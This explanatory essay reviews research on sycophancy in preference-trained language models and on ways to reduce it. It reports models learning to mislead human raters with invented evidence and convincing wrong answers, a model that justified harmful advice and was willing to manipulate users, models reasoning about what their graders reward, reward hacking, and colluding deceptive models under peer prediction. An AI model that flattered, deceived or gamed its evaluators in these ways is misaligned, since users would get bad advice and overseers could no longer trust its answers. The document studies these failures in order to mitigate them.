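Raters can also reward an answer because they don't notice that it is wrong. This is closer to Jones's self-presentation than to flattery, because the answer pleases by looking competent. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge whether answers were right. The readers had three minutes per question, the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgments.

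The table compares each model before and after preference training. "Wrong answers accepted" covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
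| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose although the answers were hardly more accurate. The judges spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so laziness doesn't explain the rise. After training, the models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests the students wrote.

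Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the original study's training. Carroll, who had co-led the work on simulated users, doesn't dispute that training on approval can reward deception. But in the passage task, the code cut texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged the remaining text too short to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward answers only for sounding right.

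Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, but gave a newer model the full passages and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They retested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human judgments. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, a milder version of the same fault.

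Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many developers cut long texts short and that busy raters can't check a long article either. The point about raters is fair, but it doesn't explain why the model should have to answer without the passage.

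The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers, so it still shows that training can make mistakes more convincing to people. The critique suggests that this happens mainly when neither the model nor the reward can track the truth, which is also when Prendergast's employee does best by telling the boss what he already thinks. When the truth was available, giving correct answers was apparently the easier way for the model to earn reward.

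### Profiles, conversations and agreement

Models can treat people differently even without training on gameable users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models on 3,298 messages. Each message contained a claim that a particular invented person might make and that deserved some challenge or qualification. Every model answered each message with nothing before it, and again with different material before it, such as a one-paragraph profile of the kind an assistant with a memory might store, or a conversation of about 32,000 tokens.

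| Added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the person making the claim | +6.97 |
| Profile of a very different person | +0.35 |
| Conversation with the person making the claim | +1.7 |
| Conversation with a very different person | +2.2 |
| Conversation about math, science and programming | −1.5 |
| Matching profile, then the technical conversation | +2.4 |

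The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, with the average rising from about 22% to 29%. The increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect of another person's profile was too small to distinguish from zero.

However, another person's conversation raised agreement slightly more than the user's own did, so the models can't have been responding only to what they had learned about the user. More likely, personal conversation sets a sociable tone that the model carries into its next reply, while pages of math set a more exacting one. The conversations also include an assistant's earlier replies, whose manner the model may imitate. Agreement still rose by 2.4 points when only about a tenth of the text was personal and the rest was technical.

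The profile results are harder to explain by tone, because both profiles describe a person in one paragraph. But the researchers wrote each message to suit its own persona, so a claim may seem more reasonable next to the right profile, where it fits the person's job, politics and history, than next to the wrong one, where it seems out of character. The model cannot detect that a profile is wrong, so if it agreed more with any user whose profile it was given, both profiles should have had an effect.

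These results concern invented people and messages designed to invite agreement, so they don't show how often memory makes models more sycophantic in practice. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### A learned policy or a habit of following context

Meta's results could arise because training taught the model to pick up signs of what a user will approve of and act on them. Or the model may just tend to continue in line with its prompt, as base models do when they defer to claims in a prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested only finished models, so they can't tell whether training on human approval contributed to the effect.

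One result slightly supports the explanation that the models follow a policy of pleasing. Some profiles suggested that the person liked agreement, and others that the person welcomed challenges. Without a profile, people who liked agreement received slightly less of it, presumably because their messages differed in other ways. With the profile, this difference disappeared, so revealing the profile raised agreement slightly more for people who wanted it. This extra effect increased the odds of agreement by about 7% for each standard deviation in how much the person wanted it, compared with 58% for adding any profile. The researchers regard the extra effect as only descriptive.

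The effect of distance instead suggests a habit of following nearby text. Placing a technical conversation after the profile cut the profile's effect by 44%, although the user and the user's wishes had not changed. But a policy of pleasing the user would also weaken in this way if the model lost track of distant information, so this observation can't show which explanation is right.

A model's own account of its reasons is not very reliable evidence. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate people for their own good. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, notes that versions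 of several leading models, saved during training, reasoned about what their grader would reward without being prompted to. Those graders are automated, so this shows that models can take an evaluator into account, but not that they flatter users for approval.

If a model disagrees more after being told that a user dislikes agreement, it could be seeking approval or following the remark as an instruction. A test that can tell these apart must use a cue that predicts approval without describing it, as the favorite-color experiment does. Nothing in ordinary text connects liking red with wanting encouragement, so the model must have learned the connection from the ratings. Training a second model with the colors reversed would confirm this if it encouraged the people who liked blue.

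That experiment shows a learned policy only in a weak sense, because the model may have acquired a reflex to encourage people who like red, without anything like an aim to be liked. Researchers could look for such an aim by changing which users reward encouragement and telling the model about the change, without training it further. The model would have a reflex if it kept encouraging people who liked red, but if it switched at once, it might be pursuing approval or just following the new information.

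For commercial assistants, the most useful comparison would be between versions of the same model before and after training on users' ratings. A company could identify users who tend to reward flattery, remove their ratings and stated preferences from the prompt, and give both versions the same messages from them and from other users. If the later version flattered everybody more, training would have made it more sycophantic in general. If the increase were concentrated among users who reward flattery, training would have taught the model to flatter those users in particular. If both versions favored those users equally, the cause would be the messages or earlier training.

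Outsiders could run a weaker test by giving Meta's profiles to open models saved after each stage of training. If the profile effect were already as large in the base model as in the final one, that would favor context-following, while if it grew during preference training, that would suggest the preferences had taught or strengthened it. But most of the preferences used to train those models came from other models rather than users, so finding no growth would be weak evidence about an assistant trained on users' thumbs-up ratings.

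## Changing who rates, what they see and when

Raters have strong reason to reward flattery if they enjoy an answer, can see which opinion it matches, and judge it before it has any consequences. A developer can change each of these conditions without changing the rest of the training.

### Asking someone other than the user

Users' approval can be a poor guide to accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions and randomly assigned nearly 400 people to one version each. On a truthfulness test in which a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to prioritize accuracy over agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for a version told to agree and validate. Yet participants found the version told to prioritize accuracy less respectful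 and less satisfying than any of the others.

About half of the participants used the assistant for feedback on two emails they had written. An AI grader that wasn't told which version of the assistant they had used found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, so the accurate version's low ratings didn't reflect worse help.

Having strangers rate answers instead of users should remove much of flattery's appeal, because strangers get no pleasure from a compliment to somebody else. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a result from the Meta audit that fits this. As the stakes of a conversation rose from low to high, the preference for the more agreeable answer grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Chatbot Arena's users but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers. People may want reassurance most when they have most to lose, though the datasets also differ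 in other ways.

Strangers may not know what the user needs, which is an obvious objection to having them rate answers. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people reported in their own posts with the labels other people and language models gave those posts. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Strangers are much better at telling whether an answer takes the user's side. When Li and colleagues asked annotators to label only that, and to disregard tone and politeness, agreement among the annotators was above 0.70.

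A developer could therefore ask users whether the assistant understood their request, and ask strangers whether it agreed too readily. The questions put to users would have to be narrow, since "Did this help?" invites the same approval as before.

Paying human raters is expensive, so many developers use a language model as the judge instead. A language model can also favor flattery. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's model Gemma compared answers using the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight, and an assistant trained this way would learn to give the kinds of answers Gemma chose.

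### Hiding the user's opinion

A judge can't reward agreement with an opinion it hasn't seen. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions where a reward model preferred the right answer and added a user's suggestion of a wrong one. Five reward models switched to the wrong answer in 22% to 55% of cases on a broad test of knowledge, and in 25% to 87% on math problems. Deleting the suggestion before scoring would prevent all of these switches.

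Telling the judge to ignore the opinion is much less effective. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash the dishes. Each prompt gave both parties' full accounts, and only the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. Labeling an account as the user's made GPT-4.1's odds of favoring it about 11,000 times higher on average. When also told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 became biased against the user.

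Christian and Mazor then gave the model a verdict from a copy of itself that saw only neutral labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q." This reduced the bias far more than any instruction did. But GPT-4.1 followed 83% of the blind verdicts that favored the user and 76% of those that didn't, so some of the bias returned once the model knew who was asking. Using the blind verdict directly would be safer for training. Human raters probably need to be blinded too, because people are also bad at disregarding what they know.

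Removing a user's stated opinion should reduce sycophancy more than removing their credentials. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a simple statement of opinion is enough to make models sycophantic and that the user's claimed expertise makes almost no difference, so a developer who deleted "I'm a professor" but left "I think it's B" would gain very little. Yao and colleagues also describe an experiment in which rewriting users' statements as questions reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions did.

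*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses the same idea without a rater. The model first answers a question that doesn't include the user's opinion, then learns to give the same answer when the user says they prefer a wrong one. The method can't make the model more accurate than it was without the opinion, but it removes the reward for changing the answer.

Hiding the user's opinion from raters has limits. An answer that begins "You're right that..." reveals it, so someone has to edit the answers too. When a user asks for feedback on their own argument, the rater has to see the argument. A rater who shares the user's mistake will still prefer the answer that repeats it.

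### Retelling a dispute from the other side

In personal disputes, the user's opinion is usually part of the story, so deleting it would leave nothing to judge. A rater can instead compare the assistant's replies to each party. Yao and colleagues note that in the *ELEPHANT* tests, models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts.

In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a model using simulated reactions from the other people a user's plan would affect. For example, when a busy researcher asks whether to let AI write their conference reviews, the model lists people the plan would affect, such as those who submitted the papers, the organizer in charge of the reviews and the researcher's partner. It drafts ten replies, and a frozen copy of the model sorts them into those that endorse the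 plan and those that push back. The copy then guesses whether each of these people, and the researcher, would accept each kind of reply. Training favors replies that everyone would accept over replies that anyone would reject.

When two posts told the same conflict from opposite sides, the original model cleared both narrators of blame in 62.9% of cases and the trained model did so in 26.6%. This measure always counts clearing both as an error, but in some quarrels neither party is to blame, so the ideal rate may be somewhat above zero. Endorsement of users who said they meant to do something harmful fell from 34.4% to 3.4% after training.

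The method also has drawbacks. On ordinary posts from the forum, the trained model more often blamed writers whom readers had cleared. Simulated bystanders can evidently be too harsh, as real ones can, even though the simulated user also has a veto. The simulations may also rely on stereotypes about how a boss or a mother-in-law would react. Some trained models began replying as one of the affected people and describing their own hurt feelings, apparently because they had learned to please the new judges too literally. Correcting this took another round of training.

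Training a model to stay neutral avoids harshness, but the neutral model that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained told a user who admitted cheating on a girlfriend that their feelings were valid. Cheng and colleagues found that models instructed to question a user's assumptions often questioned the wrong ones. When one user said their parents wouldn't let them shower, a model gave general hygiene tips. In other cases, models urged users to be more accepting of boyfriends whose behavior human advisers had called toxic.

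### An experiment with authors and strangers

Whether to replace users with other raters, give raters more information or hide users' opinions from them depends on why raters choose agreeable answers. Researchers could find out by having users and strangers rate the same answers to the users' prompts.

Researchers would ask volunteers to write to an assistant about something they believe, half about factual misconceptions and half about personal conflicts. For each message, the researchers would prepare two equally long, detailed and warm answers, one that agrees with the volunteer and one that disagrees. The volunteer would choose between them. Strangers would also choose, after saying what they believed and how confident they were. A random half of the strangers would see the message with the volunteer's opinion removed.

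The table gives invented figures for how often each group would choose the agreeing answer to a misconception if only one explanation were true.

| Why raters choose agreement | Authors | Strangers who share the belief | Strangers who don't | Strangers who share it, opinion hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They think the answer is correct | 65% | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| They enjoy hearing that they are right | 65% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
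| They like answers that support the user | 65% | 65% | 65% | 50% |

Authors behave identically in every row, so their ratings alone can't distinguish the explanations. If raters choose agreement because they believe it is correct, using strangers who share that belief won't help, and the developer needs better-informed raters. If authors enjoy hearing that they are right, the developer can use any strangers as raters. If people just like supportive answers, the developer should hide the author's opinion from raters. The cause is probably a mixture of these, and the differences between columns would show how much each contributes. A uniform 65% preference for agreement would give +0.62 on the bias statistic of Shapira and colleagues.

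Reliably detecting a difference between 65% and 50% would take about 170 choices per group. Preferences in real datasets are closer to 55%, which would require about 1,600 choices per group, each ideally from a different person. The researchers would also need to compare authors with strangers who are equally confident in the belief, since people who write about a belief may hold it more firmly than people who share it. An extra group could imagine having written the message, as HH-RLHF's raters did. If this group chose as authors do, a company could not avoid the problem by hiring crowdworkers to play the user.

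### Waiting for the consequences

Flattering advice often feels best before anyone acts on it. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore delay the rating until the rater has seen the outcome or a simulation of it.

In Liang and colleagues' main setting, a shop's chatbot knows the features of three products and a customer doesn't. The customer may need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three has it. A chatbot that says one does gets a good rating at the end of the conversation and a bad one after the television arrives. They trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A large language model played both the customers and the raters during training.

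They then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The value of a decision was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the participant paid.

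| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome were almost equal, so a company that looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. It would also have learned little from them about which customers had made a good purchase. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction before the outcome did not correlate significantly with the value of the decision.

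The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, because the chatbot can't influence it. The simulator's input includes the product the customer bought but not the sales talk. In a further test, Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training. The average value of simulated customers' decisions was −0.71 after training on immediate ratings, 0.18 after training with the large simulator and 0.12 with the small one.

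Simulating the outcome works well for televisions because a table lists their features. It is harder when someone confronts a sister about an inheritance. If the simulator is as optimistic as the assistant, it would predict that the sister will be grateful, and the flattering advice would still be rewarded. Training on hindsight also reduced sycophancy in general only slightly. On a test of how far answers shift with a user's preferences, where lower is better, the score was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight.

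How far ahead the rater looks also matters. Advice to quit a job, for example, may look good for several months before problems appear. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from ignoring later steps shrinks exponentially with the number of steps the rater sees. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, a rater who sees ten steps can still miss up to 31% of the possible value, while one who sees fifty misses at most 0.5%.

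Real outcomes also involve luck. A good plan can fail, and a rater who knows that it failed may struggle to remember how sensible it looked beforehand. Luck averages out over many cases, but when successes or failures are rare, this would take a great many ratings. The shopping experiment avoided this difficulty because a television either has the feature or lacks it.

### Helping raters find mistakes

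Sometimes raters have access to the facts but can't find the error in time, as when paid judges accepted convincing wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A second model can point out possible errors, or two models can argue for opposite verdicts.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems, with weaker models as judges. Debate improved the judges' verdicts only when the critic was better at spotting wrong answers than the judge was alone, and the judge could use what the critic said. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, which is necessary if training is to stop rewarding convincing errors.

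An example with invented numbers shows why the critic's quality matters. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and a rater working alone accepts 80% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. The rater is then correct 57.5% of the time. Now suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and the rater is persuaded by half of the objections. The rater now accepts 39% of wrong answers and 72% of right ones, and is correct 66.5% of the time. If the critic instead objected to half of the answers regardless of quality, the rater would be correct 55.6% of the time, which is worse than working alone.

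A critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones can also fail to convince a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a critic to assess another model's solutions, using the correct answers as a guide. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when the reward depended on its own verdict, but it progressed slowly when the reward depended on bringing an AI judge to the correct verdict.

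Assistance can also mislead human raters. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two cases in which all three unassisted raters were right and all three assisted raters were wrong. In one, the raters guessed which of two answers a participant had preferred. The assistant objected that the questions about a movie at the end of the preferred answer seemed out of place without more context. The participant presumably had that context, but the assisted raters chose the other answer.

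In the other case, raters judged whether a trader's message about an insider tip was deceptive. The assisted raters saw arguments for both verdicts, and all of them chose the wrong one. On average, they were less confident than the unassisted raters, who chose the right one. These cases show how help can go wrong, but not how often. The risk is greatest on hard questions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examined fact-checking items on which an AI system had relatively low confidence, and found that the assistant was less accurate on them than the people it was supposed to help.

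Most of this research concerns errors that someone can check. The programming and logic study didn't use its verdicts to train a model, and its researchers only conjecture that debate would help with vaguer tasks. A critic could still help with a flattering reply to a business plan, for example by listing the costs it left out.

### Scoring answers against other answers

When nobody can check an answer, a developer can still test whether it helps predict others' answers. Economists call this peer prediction. It is based on the idea that honest answers to the same question have the truth in common.

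Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert has just read receives

score = ln *P*(other's answer, given this answer) − ln *P*(other's answer).

Suppose two advisers each predict whether a business plan will succeed. Success and failure are equally likely, and each adviser is independently right 80% of the time. Honest advisers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 68% of the time. An expert who knows this and sees one adviser's answer raises the probability that the other will give the same answer from 50% to 68%. An adviser scores ln(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, for a match and ln(0.32/0.5), or −0.45, for a mismatch. The table shows one adviser's average score if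 the other is honest.

| Strategy | Answers match | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Report one's own view | 68% | +0.07 |
| Answer at random | 50% | −0.07 |
| Report the opposite | 32% | −0.21 |

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts start with the same expectations, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. This does not require anyone to know whether the plan succeeded. With enough varied participants and experts, the result holds approximately even when their expectations differ.

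But there are other equilibria. If both advisers report the opposite of what they think, they still match 68% of the time and get the same reward as honest ones. Flattery is a more specific problem, because the user's message gives every participant the same opinion to repeat. Suppose users are equally likely to be optimistic or pessimistic, and both advisers echo them. An expert that hasn't read the message, but has learned that the advisers always match, will give each of them a reward of ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, about ten times the reward for honesty. The proof doesn't cover this case, since it assumes participants can only report or distort their own private answers.

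The remedy in peer prediction is to show the expert the user's message, which a blind rater would not see. The expert can then predict when an adviser will echo the user, so echoing earns nothing. But if all the other advisers echo, an honest adviser also earns nothing, so no adviser has a reason to be the first to stop.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model that they had first trained to deceive. Training on peer prediction scores restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. The scores also helped identify the misleading model from Wen and colleagues' experiment. But the same training barely changed a model that had not been trained to deceive.

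Small experts often did better than large ones, perhaps because they can't work out the answer themselves and have to rely on what they read. This makes the method most attractive when every available judge is much weaker than the model it assesses. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores were slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. However, a judge of that size that simply graded the answers did better than any of the peer prediction experts.

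Collusion was a problem in one test with four participants. The expert penalized deceivers when there was only one but rewarded them when there were two or three. A smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

How closely scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Across topics in mathematics, average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where topics with higher scores tended to have less accurate answers. Personal advice, where flattery is most common, resembles the humanities more than mathematics.

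None of these tests involved users who stated an opinion, and related research suggests that sycophancy would be a hard case. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to give consistent answers reliably reduced reward hacking, such as writing code that passes particular tests without solving the problem, but consistently made sycophancy worse. The likely reason is that agreeing with the user is a simple strategy that works for any prompt. Models with 8 and 70 billion parameters also differed only about a tenth as much on the sycophancy prompts as on the reward-hacking ones. Adding a larger model of the same family to the group may therefore just add another model that agrees with the user.

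## Changing what is rewarded

A developer can change what training rewards while keeping the same raters, by correcting the reward after they have made their choices. In the most precise proposal, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false stance.

### A penalty for agreement

The corrected reward for an answer *y* to a message with a false stance is

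*r*(*y*) − *λA*(*y*),

where *A*(*y*) is again 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The size of the penalty is

*λ* = (1/*β*) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀),

or zero if this number is negative. As before, *β* is the optimization pressure, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights, exp(*β r*), of agreeing and correcting answers.

In the earlier example, where raters prefer agreement 55% of the time, *m*₁ is 7.4 and *m*₀ is 1 at pressure 10. The penalty is therefore ln(7.4)/10, or 0.20, which equals the reward gap between agreeing and correcting. With the penalty, agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 76%.

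When rewards vary more, the penalty needed depends on the pressure. In the earlier case, a tenth of agreeing answers get a reward of 2, the rest get 0, and every correction gets 1. No penalty is needed at pressure 1, because training reduces agreement anyway. At pressure 5, the few highly rewarded answers dominate (*m*₁ is about 2,200 and *m*₀ about 148), and the penalty has to be 0.54.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty is the smallest correction that works. Among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, it produces the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model ordinary training would have produced. Training can shift probability between agreeing and correcting answers or within each group, but only shifts between the groups change how often the model agrees. The penalty multiplies the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, so a clear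 answer keeps its advantage over a muddled one in the same group. It shifts just enough probability between the groups to restore the starting rate of agreement.

The guarantee is modest, because the model keeps whatever sycophancy it started with. A developer could double the penalty in the first example, which would reduce agreement with false claims to about 5%. But the formula applies only to messages with a false stance, and a developer often can't tell which those are. Suppose the starting model agrees with correct claims 90% of the time and the reward gap is the same. Applying the doubled penalty to every message would then reduce agreement with correct claims to 55%.

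The benefit is also proved only in theory, since Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. They think sycophancy is fairly easy to reduce if agreement can be detected reliably. Reducing it without losing the other benefits of preference training is harder, and they leave measuring any such loss to future work.

Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman tested a penalty of this kind in 2024. Their method uses a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a property of a text, here agreement with the user, from a model's activations. According to Shapira and colleagues, subtracting such an estimate from the reward made the answers chosen by best-of-*N* selection less sycophantic. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, presents the method as a general way to reduce behavior that preference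 training doesn't discourage enough.

Best-of-*N* selection only chooses among answers the model already writes. Training changes the model, so it can also make the model better at writing agreeable answers that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues expect any practical detector to make mistakes that training could exploit, because users often only imply a stance and neutrality is hard to distinguish from mild endorsement.

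Suppose the detector in the first example misses a fifth of agreeing answers, perhaps those that agree by leaving out an objection. Of the starting model's answers, 24% agree and are detected, 6% agree and are missed, and 70% correct the user. If the developer applies the penalty of 0.20 at pressure 10, detected agreement falls to 17%, but undetected agreement rises to 32%. The developer would see an improvement even though the true rate of agreement rose from 30% to about 50%.

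### Rewards for verified answers

Where a program can check an answer, a developer can reward correctness directly and needs no agreement detector. Shapira and colleagues cite software tests and proof checkers as examples, and note that if such a reward still favors agreement with false claims, the check is badly specified. In the earlier model of an adviser and an evaluator, when rewards were equal, honesty was the better strategy once more than two thirds of cases were verified. On math or programming exercises, a developer can verify every case.

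But verification teaches a model how to treat a user's opinion only if the training messages contain opinions. Rewarding a model for solving exercises with no suggested answer doesn't directly affect what it does when a user insists on a wrong solution. The developer therefore has to add suggested answers to the exercises, and it matters how many of them are right.

Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly, and every suggestion added in training is a randomly chosen wrong option. In 10% of cases, the model's first choice is wrong and matches the suggestion. If its second choice is right in half of those cases, the model can raise its accuracy to 75% by always rejecting the suggestion and switching to its second choice. Training would reward that habit, and the model would then contradict every user who suggested the right answer. Including correct suggestions about as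 often as real users are right removes this incentive.

Success on checkable tasks may not carry over to opinions and advice. A model might learn to work out its own view in general before considering the user's, or it might learn something narrower, such as ignoring suggestions in math problems. The experiments with simulated users showed that a model can learn to behave differently based on a cue as trivial as someone's favorite color. The difference between a math exercise and a quarrel with a roommate is far more obvious, so a model could learn to treat those differently too.

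OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose during training with verifiable rewards, although that stage also included general chat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised users far less on chemistry than on moral reasoning. The cause of that difference is unknown, but one would expect it if models learned restraint mainly where answers can be checked.

### Judges that follow written rules

When no program can check the answers, a developer can write rules for good answers and have a language model score each answer by them. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this approach, because written rules need not reproduce raters' preference for agreement. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed in an experiment with AI judges that rules can also introduce such a preference by accident.

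They picked the 20 values for that experiment from 3,602 derived from 308,210 real conversations with AI. Most of the values sound harmless, but the judge's grading criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalized those that "challenge the user's position."

These rubrics led to more inappropriate agreement than paired rubrics that favored the opposite values. This was true for all 20 values, and the average difference was 2.95 percentage points. The table shows the largest differences.

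| Value in the rubric | Increase in inappropriate agreement over the paired rubric (points) |
|---|---|
| Supportiveness | 5.98 |
| Narrative integrity | 4.66 |
| Social harmony | 3.97 |
| Responsiveness | 3.73 |
| User compliance | 3.73 |
| Average of all 20 | 2.95 |

Compared with a neutral judge, emphasizing the values accounted for about 2 of the 2.95 points, and emphasizing their opposites for only about 1. Telling a judge to reward less kindness therefore does not reduce sycophancy very much. Suppressing empathy did not bring the rate below the neutral judge's. Emphasizing mentorship did not raise it, perhaps because people expect a mentor to correct them. Each of these two results comes from a single model tested on about 3,300 messages, so chance could easily account for a one-point difference.

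Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show how common accidental sycophancy is in deployed systems, since they picked the values for their likely effect and trained only one small model. It does show that a developer should check what a rubric implies about disagreement, even if a word like "supportive" seems self-explanatory.

The training method in this experiment, GRPO, could make even a faint preference of the judge matter. The model writes several answers to each message, and training pushes toward or away from each one according to

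(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose four answers score 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.2, and only the last agrees with the user. Its score is 1.73 standard deviations above the average, and would still be if it were 9.0. A judge's slight preference for agreement can therefore affect training as much as a strong one, as long as the answers score alike in other respects. If they also differ in accuracy or clarity, the slight preference has less effect.

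### Training models to be warm

Training a model to be friendly may also make it sycophantic. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher showed in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase their sycophancy. This can happen even if no rater prefers false answers. Warmth and agreement presumably often occur together in the text a model learns from, so training that strengthens one may strengthen the other.

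Reducing sycophancy may therefore make replies colder, and users of GPT-5.4-mini did find the version told to put accuracy first less respectful. But a reply can be kind without accepting the user's theory, so the difficulty is rewarding kindness without letting it offset an error.

How a judge combines its scores can determine whether training rewards ingratiation. Suppose it grades accuracy and warmth out of 10 and adds the two scores. A warm but false answer with 2 for accuracy and 10 for warmth gets 12 points, while a blunt correction with 9 and 2 gets 11, so training favors the false answer. If the judge instead counts warmth only when accuracy is at least 7, the false answer gets 2 points and the blunt correction still gets 11. A warm correction with 9 and 8 gets 17, so training still rewards warmth in accurate answers. This works only if the judge can recognize the accurate answer,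 which is hardest in personal advice.

### The same answer whatever the user thinks

A developer who doesn't know the right answer can still require that the user's stance not change the model's answer. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent, writes this kind of requirement as

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*).

Here *x* is a message, *g* changes something that shouldn't matter, such as which answer the user says they prefer, and *f* is the model's answer. Training penalizes the model for answering differently when only the user's stated preference changes.

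*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* tested two versions of this idea on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one that trains the model's written answers to stay the same and one that trains its internal activations to do so. Both reduced sycophancy equally well. Because the model learns from its own current answers, it also doesn't pick up outdated habits from an old dataset.

Consistency training on finished answers doesn't always work. In an example from *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), a version of Qwen3 8B trained this way answers a question about inflation after a user has suggested a wrong option. The model first notes that inflation reduces the value of savings, then argues that households will save more to make up for it. The expected answer is presumably that inflation discourages saving. In the paper's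 own method, a teacher that sees the question without the suggestion guides a student that sees it with the suggestion. The student learns from answers it writes itself, so the training can address the point where its reasoning starts to drift toward the user's option.

These results seem to conflict with *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, which found that consistency training made sycophancy worse. The results probably differ because "consistency" can mean different things. Comparing answers given with and without the user's stance reveals its influence, but comparing several answers to the same message does not, since a model that always agrees with the user is consistent. The paper recommends testing a model's safety after any consistency training, whether or not the model has also had preference training.

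Ignoring the user's view can also make a model less accurate, because the view may be informative. Suppose a model is 95% likely to be right on half of all questions and 65% likely on the other half, and users are right 70% of the time on both. If the model always ignores the user, it is right 80% of the time, much better than the 70% it would get by always deferring. If it defers only on the questions it is unsure about, it is right 82.5% of the time.

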